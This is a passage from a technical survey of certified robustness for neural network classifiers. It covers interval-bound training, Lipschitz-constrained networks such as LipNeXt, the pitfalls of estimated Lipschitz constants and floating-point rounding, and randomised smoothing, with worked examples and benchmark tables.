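Adversarial training, which trains the network on the outputs of an attack, does not make networks easy to certify either. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives an example for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. An adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 73.26% under a standard suite of attacks, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of the 500 images tried. A network of the same design with IBP bounds in its loss had 70.71% accuracy under attack and a certified accuracy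 of 64.4%. Some of the uncertified images that survived the attacks may still be vulnerable. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that survived 200 steps of projected gradient descent from ten random starts, although an exhaustive search found a perturbation that made the network classify it as a two.

### A loss built from the bounds

Most classifiers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the correct class. The loss falls as m rises, so inserting a lower bound on the margin gives an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball. Gowal and colleagues trained on the sum

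κ·L(clean) + (1 − κ)·L(IBP bound).

The first term is the loss at the original image. The second is the same loss with every margin replaced by its IBP lower bound.

In the worked example of the previous section, at ε = 0.1, the margin was 0.5 at the centre of the ball, its true minimum was 0.1, and the IBP bound was −0.1. The corresponding losses are 0.47, 0.64 and 0.74. With κ = 1/2, the training loss is 0.61, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.64, so a low training loss does not by itself guarantee robustness. The trained network must still be verified, for which any sound method can be used.

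Minimising this loss at the full radius from the start is unstable, because the intervals in an untrained network grow quickly with depth. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which gives the ordinary loss. They slowly lowered κ to 1/2 and raised ε to its final value, which could exceed the radius used for testing. Later work shortened this schedule by starting from smaller random weights, which keep the intervals from growing too large early in training.

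Interval bounds are crude, but in 2018 Gowal and colleagues got surprisingly good results by training networks with them, outperforming earlier methods that used tighter bounds and took more computation. The best certified accuracy rose from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at 0.3. They also trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, which reached a certified accuracy of 6.13% at 1/255, where always guessing the same class would score 0.1%.

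### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

CROWN-IBP is a compromise between IBP and CROWN. It computes intervals for the hidden neurons by IBP and then makes a single CROWN pass backwards from the margin, so it avoids the repeated passes that make CROWN computationally intensive. Training usually shifts gradually from this bound to the plain IBP bound.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training on tighter relaxations has consistently done worse than training on IBP. This is surprising, because a tighter bound brings the loss closer to the one we would like to minimise. One of the two explanations they cite from earlier work is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. CROWN usually bounds an unstable ReLU from below by either 0 or its input y, whichever leaves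 the smaller gap. On the interval [−1, 0.99] it uses 0. On [−1, 1.01] it uses y, which can be as low as −1. A tiny change in the weights can thus make the bound jump, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. For the same change, the IBP interval only moves from [0, 0.99] to [0, 1.01].

The other explanation is that IBP training changes the network so that its interval bounds become tighter, while training on other relaxations does not. Neither explanation implies that loose bounds are better in principle. De Palma cites work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and a recent attempt to overcome the optimisation problem by smoothing the loss.

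How much CROWN-IBP helps also seems to depend on the size of the ball. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP beat plain IBP by about five points of certified accuracy at 2/255. The best settings at that radius kept a substantial share of the CROWN-IBP bound until the end of training, while those at 8/255 reduced it almost to zero. A larger ball makes more ReLUs unstable, which may be why the tighter bound is harder to train on at 8/255.

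### Combining bounds with attacks

Training on interval bounds alone greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. To recover some of this accuracy, more recent methods combine an attack, which underestimates the worst loss, with IBP, which overestimates it.

SABR, introduced in 2023, first runs an attack and then propagates a small box around the point it found. The box has half-width τε, with τ between 0 and 1, and SABR shifts its centre if necessary to keep the box inside the ball. In the worked example, the attack ends at (1.1, 0.4), where the margin is 0.1. With τ = 0.2, the small box has half-width 0.02 and centre (1.08, 0.42). The margin at the centre is 0.18, and IBP subtracts 6 × 0.02 to give a bound of 0.06. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.1 than the −0.1 that IBP gives for the whole ball. But the bound covers only the small box, so the margin could be lower elsewhere in the ball.

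MTL-IBP adds the two losses directly:

α·L(verified) + (1 − α)·L(adversarial).

L(verified) uses the IBP bound for the whole ball, and L(adversarial) is the loss at the point found by the attack. A related loss, CC-IBP, averages the margins instead and then computes one loss from the result. De Palma calls losses of this kind expressive, because changing one parameter shifts them continuously from pure adversarial training to pure IBP training. Useful values of α can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a similar loss on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, ordinary accuracy rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

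Networks trained this way depend more on computationally intensive verification. The original MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with incomplete methods and 63.24% with branch and bound. At 8/255 the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, so branch and bound added less than one percentage point.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each of these methods can give up ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, or the reverse, so a comparison of one network per method depends heavily on which networks the researchers chose. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, reduced this problem by implementing the methods in one library and tuning each by grid search. But it tuned for certified accuracy alone, which sometimes lowered ordinary accuracy considerably.

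Kaulen and colleagues compared the whole trade-off curves between standard and certified accuracy for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. A network is on the curve, or Pareto front, if no other network found by the search is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one. For each method, they ran three searches of 100 trials on each benchmark. Each search used earlier results to predict which settings would most extend the curve, and adjusted all the settings together, including the learning rate, the schedules for κ and ε, and the attack strength.

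During the search, the team measured certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, because complete verification of every trial would have taken too long. They then ran αβ-CROWN on the networks on the final curves, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All the main experiments used the same seven-layer convolutional architecture.

The table shows CTBench's result for each method beside the result for the network that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their curve for comparison. Each cell gives ordinary (clean) accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

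| Benchmark | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
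| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Earlier studies had undertuned some methods. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy at 2/255. One reason is that later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the clean loss to the loss computed from the bound, which matters for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. Newer methods had been undertuned too, and SABR gained more than eleven points of clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

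At the two smaller radii, SABR tended to be better for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed networks to the combined curve. Plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy of the new results in the table, but its lead over MTL-IBP is too small to be meaningful. Its 35.35% is only about three points above what Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled. They found much the same on MNIST at 0.3, where tuned IBP had a certified accuracy of 94.00% and MTL-IBP had 93.73%.

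All the figures in the table probably overestimate performance on new images, because both CTBench and the main experiments chose settings by test-set accuracy. To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The resulting curves were always worse than those tuned on the test set at 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255. Holding out images can also leave fewer for training, which could explain part of the difference.

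The search trained each network only once, so it could favour settings that did well by chance. When the team retrained the selected settings with three random seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points, and they disregard smaller differences. For some methods, the quick verification used in the search also ranked networks differently from complete verification with αβ-CROWN. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the two rankings of the networks on the final curve had a correlation of only 0.33, so the search may have discarded some networks that complete verification would have favoured.

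A long verification time limit seems to matter less than careful tuning. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 curves unchanged and reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Adversarially trained networks have high accuracy but are hard to certify. Two methods published in 2026 use such a network as a teacher for a certifiable student, a technique called distillation.

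De Palma's version, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss when the activations in the student's last hidden layer differ from the teacher's. The penalty uses both the student's activations under attack and their IBP bounds. Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, average clean accuracy rose from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, only clean accuracy clearly improved, by about a point. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, certified accuracy at 1/255 was 14.12%, compared with 13.56% without the teacher and 6.13% for Gowal and colleagues in 2018.

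Melis and colleagues transfer the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α)·KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α·L(IBP bound).

The teacher's probabilities are fixed, so minimising the KL term amounts to adversarial training with these probabilities as the labels. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 6%, the loss is lowest when the margin between them is log(0.90/0.06), or about 2.7. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother.

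AD-CERT had a certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet. When both methods used the same teacher and software, AD-CERT beat CC-Dist by 5.40 points of certified accuracy at 2/255, but CC-Dist had the higher clean accuracy. The size of this lead is doubtful, because CC-Dist certified only 59.80% in that comparison, well below De Palma's own result. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

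They also compared AD-CERT with the CTBench figures for older methods. The MTL-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues tuned for Tiny ImageNet reached 30.67% certified accuracy without a teacher, higher than either distillation method achieved, so better tuning has so far helped more than a teacher on that benchmark.

### Sequence models

Xie and Alanwar applied IBP to models that process a text one word at a time and update an internal state. The models classified film reviews, and the attacker could replace any word with a close synonym. A network represents each word as a vector, so the perturbation set for a word is a box that contains its vector and those of up to eight synonyms.

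Xie and Alanwar could not certify any review on the ordinarily trained models with any method they tried. After IBP training, plain IBP certified 46.0% and 51.0% of the reviews on two versions of Mamba, an architecture designed for long sequences, while CROWN-IBP certified only 9.0% on each. Both methods were applied to the same trained networks, so these results compare them for verification, not training. CROWN-IBP is nominally tighter because it uses linear bounds, but the intervals it computed for the inner layers were wider than those from Xie and Alanwar's IBP program. Full CROWN was too slow for a conclusive comparison, finishing on only 5 of 30 short reviews within 30 minutes per bound.

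IBP does well on Mamba partly because of how its state changes. Each number h in the state follows the rule

new h = a·h + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and both a and u depend on the input. If we fix a and let u have half-width r_u, the half-width r of h becomes a·r + r_u. This is exact, because multiplying by a non-negative number involves no cancellation for IBP to miss. The error therefore comes from computing the intervals for a and u, and the update itself does not compound it.

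Other state updates can make the intervals grow exponentially. Xie and Alanwar give the example of a two-number state multiplied at each step by the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6). The matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15%, so the effect of old perturbations fades. But the absolute values in each row sum to 1.2, so the IBP intervals grow by about 20% per step. For inputs that vary by at most ε, the true state always stays within 4.7ε of zero, while the IBP half-width after 50 steps is over 22,000ε. LSTM and GRU networks, two older designs, have a similar problem. IBP could not certify any change, however small, to a single word 128 or more words before the end, whereas CROWN still gave useful bounds at a distance of 64 words.

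Training on short texts can also produce certificates that fail on longer ones. In Mamba, a part of the state with a close to 1 forgets slowly and takes in new information slowly. With a = 0.9999, its interval reaches only about 5% of its eventual width after 512 words. If the training reviews are no longer than 512 words, training can reduce the loss by moving a closer to 1 in parts of the state instead of making those parts robust.

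Xie and Alanwar add a bound for unlimited text to the loss, computed from the width at which the intervals settle. Combined with a cap on how slowly the state may forget, this worked well for a simplified GRU, which reached 83.7% clean accuracy. For 72.2% of the reviews, it had a certificate that held after any number of copies of a given passage, even with synonyms substituted in every copy. With the same training method, two of three Mamba models fell below 78% clean accuracy. The models have only two layers. When the preceding text could be any sequence of words from a set of eight or more, neither model certified any reviews.

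### Training images from a diffusion model

Certified training also benefits from more data, which a diffusion model can generate. The learned distribution affects only which weights training finds, not whether the certificate is valid.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) prepares the images using a diffusion model that generates them for a requested class, so each image comes with a label. It then uses an ordinary classifier to score how well each image fits its label, and discards the lowest-scoring 20%. That classifier had been pre-trained on 940 million other photographs, so the filtering brings in information from outside the original dataset.

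Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained networks on a mix of real images and randomly chosen images from a diffusion model. The diffusion model had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. In each pass through the data, 70% of the images were generated and 30% were real. They tested four network designs that get their certificates from Lipschitz constants, so the results do not show how much IBP-trained networks would gain from generated images.

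All four designs improved with generated images. For SortNet on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best certified accuracy rose from 39.72% with real images alone to 41.78%, well above that of the IBP-trained networks at this radius. Versions trained without dropout, a common method that randomly switches off neurons to limit overfitting, gained more, up to 5.28 points. The generated images evidently helped limit overfitting too. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28%. Altstidl and colleagues found that the gap between a network's training and test accuracy was a good predictor of how much it would gain.

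The benefit of more generated images levels off. SortNet without dropout reached 41.76% with one million and 41.78% with ten million. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, but SortNet gained far less between one and ten million images. According to the same paper, the best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. On the fitted trend, approaching its predicted ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations.

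## Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Interval bounds require a separate calculation for every input. A Lipschitz constant is computed once per network, and certifying an input then takes only the scores from an ordinary forward pass.

Let F(x) be the vector of scores for an input x. A number L is a valid ℓ2 Lipschitz bound for F if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂ for all inputs x and x′.

Suppose class y has the highest score at x, with a margin of m, and a perturbation δ changes the scores by the vector v = F(x + δ) − F(x). The lead of y over a rival class j then changes by v_y − v_j. This is the dot product of v with a vector that contains one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros. That vector has length √2, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

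|v_y − v_j| ≤ √2·‖v‖₂ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖₂.

The predicted class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least m on the original input, so the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖₂ is below m/(√2·L). *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this result to certify deep networks.

For example, let the scores be 3.0 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and 0.5 for "ship", and let L = 2. The margin is 1.4 and the certified radius is 1.4/(2√2), or about 0.495. A perturbation of that size can move the score vector by at most 0.99. In the worst case, "cat" loses 0.7 and "dog" gains 0.7, so both end at 2.3.

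If the last layer is linear, Tsuzuku and colleagues get a larger radius by treating each rival class separately. Let L′ be a Lipschitz bound for everything before the last layer, and let w_y and w_j be the last layer's weight vectors for classes y and j. The lead of y over j then changes by at most L′·‖w_y − w_j‖₂·‖δ‖₂. Similar classes often have similar weight vectors, which makes this bound smaller. With w_y = (1, 0) and w_j = (0.8, 0.6), the radius is three times the one from the general formula.

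### Why the product of layer norms is too large

A linear layer with weight matrix W has a Lipschitz constant equal to the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Biases don't affect this constant, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The product of all the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

This bound assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1 and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, each has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so their Lipschitz constant is 1.

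The product bound's error multiplies with depth. Delattre and Cao give the example of a 110-layer linear network whose constant is about 235 and whose product bound is about 10 billion. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that the product bound for ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, was about 10⁴⁰ times the steepest slope they measured at 200,000 ImageNet photographs. The steepest slope in a sample is only a lower bound on the true constant, but searching for steeper places in a smaller network raised the slopes by less than a factor of two.

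Calculating a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that even approximating it is hard in general. Even the exact constant would certify only a small radius for an ordinary network, because small changes to the input can change the output sharply. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the example of a 56-layer network whose margin on one CIFAR-10 image fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

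### Layers with a constant of one

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network, and the product bound cannot grow with depth. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. But a matrix with a spectral norm of 1 can still shrink differences along some directions. If ten layers each halve the differences along the same direction, those differences shrink about a thousandfold, and the margins that depend on them shrink too.

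Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector. There are three main ways to train them:

- A penalty in the loss can push WᵀW towards I. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so the constant may exceed 1.
- The network can learn an unrestricted matrix θ and use W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, this formula gives a rotation. The drawback is that training has to compute the matrix exponential, or a similar function, at every step.
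- The optimiser can start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal.

The activation function matters too, because ReLU can discard the distance between two values. It maps −1 and −3, for example, to the same value. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort their neurons in pairs, replacing (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)), which only reorders the numbers. Another design subtracts a multiple of the ReLU output from the layer's input. With one neuron, this folds the input space along a plane, which never moves two points further apart. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many of these layers in a software library.

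Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no Lipschitz constant because it multiplies functions of the input together, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows. Researchers have designed Lipschitz substitutes, but according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, no transformer has yet reached certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A small constant is of little use if the margins are also small. Scaling up the last layer doesn't help, because it multiplies m and L by the same factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore change the training loss. For a target radius c, they add √2·c·L to every score except the correct class's, so that score has to exceed the others by the margin the certificate requires.

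### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach up to networks with two billion parameters. Its optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix computed from the gradient and satisfying Aᵀ = −A. Since exp(A) is orthogonal, so is the product. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … approximate exp(A) accurately enough. For a rotation by 0.01 radians, these three terms stretch vectors by only about one part in a billion. Such errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

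An image classifier also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually by convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of those around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts in place of general convolutions. In each block, it moves a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before and after the shift. The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. At the end, the network summarises each channel by its Euclidean length over all positions. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10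 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The table compares LipNeXt with the strongest earlier designs on CIFAR-10. The radii are ℓ2 distances, so the figures can't be compared with the ℓ∞ results for interval training. Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 of a step each.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
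|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The fairest comparison is between BRONet and the smallest LipNeXt, which are about the same size. Their clean accuracy is almost equal, and LipNeXt's lead in certified accuracy grows from 0.6 points at the smallest radius to 3.4 at the largest. AOL and SLL have higher certified accuracy at 108/255 but much lower clean accuracy. Enlarging LipNeXt without more data raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting, and adding images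 from a diffusion model to the training set fixed it. In the last two rows, LipNeXt has over seven times as many parameters as BRONet, so much of its lead there may come from its size.

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for two radii. At a radius of 1, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. The earlier best, LiResNet, which has 51 million parameters, had 18.8% and 14.2%. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. The best earlier network trained without generated images, a version of BRONet, had a certified accuracy of 37.6%. With generated images, BRONet reached 40.7%, half a point below LipNeXt, which did not use them on ImageNet.

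Certification adds almost no time to an ordinary prediction. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used Lipschitz networks to label every pixel in images of street scenes. Certifying a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image took less than 0.1 seconds and was about 600 times faster than with randomised smoothing.

### CLEVER and the danger of estimating the constant

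For an ordinary network, it is tempting to estimate the constant by sampling. Only the slope near the input matters, so we can replace the global constant with a local one, the steepest slope of the margin within a ball of radius R around x. If L_x is at least this slope, the prediction is constant within m/L_x or R, whichever is smaller. (The factor √2 disappears because L_x applies to the margin itself.)

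In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score of this kind called CLEVER. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball, computes the slope at each point, and records the steepest in each batch. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed when batches are large. CLEVER fits the 500 maxima with a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, and uses the estimate of that upper end as L_x.

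The estimate can be too low, because a network can be steep in a region so small that no sample lands there. Dividing the margin by too small a number then gives too large a radius, and the claimed ball can contain adversarial examples. Weng and colleagues found such cases when they attacked image classifiers to make them predict the least likely class. The attack succeeded with a perturbation smaller than the CLEVER score for 25% of the images on Inception-v3 and 4% on two other networks. They note that most of the differences were fairly small.

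Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. He put a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network to round every pixel value up to a multiple of 1/255. Ordinary digital images already have such values, so the network classifies them as before and is just as vulnerable. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero at every sampled point and returns its maximum score, R.

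A staircase has jumps and therefore no Lipschitz constant, so it falls outside CLEVER's stated scope. Goodfellow, who argues that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", brings it within scope by replacing the jumps with steep ramps. Suppose the ramps take up a fraction 10⁻¹² of each step. For a CIFAR-10 image, CLEVER samples 512,000 points with 3,072 coordinates each, or about 1.6 billion values. The chance that any of them falls on a ramp is about 0.2%, so CLEVER would almost certainly miss the ramps, which are 10¹² times as steep as the original function.

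*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER takes many random samples, so some are likely to fall outside regions with misleading slopes. It also proposes replacing staircase layers with a smooth function when computing slopes. This helps if the user knows the layer is there, but Goodfellow's objection was that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails.

CLEVER's estimates can be quite accurate on ordinary small networks. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER with a method that proves its bounds, and finds that CLEVER's constants were about 1% too low on average. That accuracy makes CLEVER useful for comparing networks, but a constant that is too low gives a radius that is too large, so the radius is not a certificate. The same applies to any method that takes its constant from CLEVER, including one based on Gaussian mixtures.

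### Assumptions behind the certificate

The derivation needs a valid upper bound on L and a network that computes its scores exactly. It assumes nothing about the data, and it applies to any other classifier with a proven bound, including some built from diffusion models.

Power iteration, a common way of computing the spectral norm, can give an invalid bound even for a single matrix. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW, rescales it to length 1, and measures how much W stretches it. W cannot stretch any vector by a factor of more than ‖W‖₂, so the estimates approach the true value from below. For a matrix that multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 1, the true norm is 2, but starting from (0.6, 0.8), the first two estimates are 1.44 and 1.92. If a program stops early and underestimates the norm of each of ten layers by 1%, the certified radius is about 11% too large.

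Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm. Each step tightens this bound by multiplying the current matrix by its own transpose, recomputing the bound, and taking the root that returns it to the original scale. For the same matrix, the successive bounds are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. It is safe to stop at any point because every value is an upper bound.

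Software errors can also invalidate the bound. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found a bug in a published certifier that made its computed constant far too small when a layer had tiny weights. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the predictions essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified. They wrote a replacement that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved its code correct with a program verifier.

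The replacement still assumes that the network computes exactly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* shows that this assumption can lead to false certificates. For three normally trained networks, a search found them only at radii of about 10⁻⁶ or less, and found none for test images at the usual radii. An attacker who controls the weights can cause false certificates at larger radii by adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect from the scores. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic and leaves the Lipschitz constant the same, but neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors become large. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the verified program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. The search found adversarial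 examples for 24 of the certified images.

Increasing L would not fix this, because rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The paper's solution is to allow for the largest possible rounding error, as with interval bounds, but here over the whole ball.

LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format to save time and memory, so rounding could also make its certified radii too large. If rounding left each of 64 matrices with a spectral norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the product of the norms would be about 1.066, and the radii would be almost 7% too large. Computing an upper bound on each norm after training, and dividing the margin by the product of these bounds, would remove this error.

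## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only the network's output labels, whereas interval bounds and Lipschitz constants require a calculation through every layer. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and certifies the most common label.

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g labels an input x with the class that f is most likely to return for x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose that f returns class A with probability at least p_A under this noise, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that g then returns A everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

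R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Earlier guarantees for the same kind of vote, including one derived from differential privacy, gave smaller radii.

For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.12 = 0.53. Most implementations estimate only p_A and set p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and reduces the radius here to 0.42. The reduction is small when one class gets nearly all the votes. With p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

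### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

For two classes and a fixed perturbation δ, we know that f returns class A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and we want to show that it returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. Since f could be any function with this p_A, we look for the one that makes the second share as small as possible.

At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original cloud is

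exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²/2)/σ²).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier assigns A to the points with the lowest ratios, because they add the least probability after the shift relative to their contribution to p_A. Any other classifier with the same p_A could lower its probability of A after the shift by exchanging some high-ratio points for low-ratio ones. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses. The worst classifier therefore returns A exactly on the half-space δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖₂Φ⁻¹(p_A).

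Along the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the shift brings the centre ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations closer to it. The share of A after the shift is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which exceeds one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a perturbation of length 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the vote, and one of length 1.16 may leave it with only 50%.

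Another proof uses the fact that σΦ⁻¹(P(f(x + ε) = A)), as a function of x, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Smoothing thus produces a function with a known Lipschitz constant from any base classifier, without restricting its layers.

The radius R is tight in the sense that no method using only p_A and p_B can certify a larger one. Cohen and colleagues show that for every perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same p_A and p_B at x but a different vote at x + δ. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing leaves every prediction unchanged and R equals the distance to the decision boundary.

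For other classifiers, R can be far smaller than the true robust radius. Suppose f takes one real number as input and returns class B between −0.613 and 0.613 and class A everywhere else. With σ = 1, class A gets 54% of the vote at 0 and more at every other point, so g always returns A and its true robust radius is infinite. The certified radius at 0 is only Φ⁻¹(0.54), or about 0.1.

### Estimating the vote

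The certification algorithm estimates p_A by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies of the input, typically 100, and choose the most frequent label.
2. Run it on many new noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how often it returns that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is valid with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

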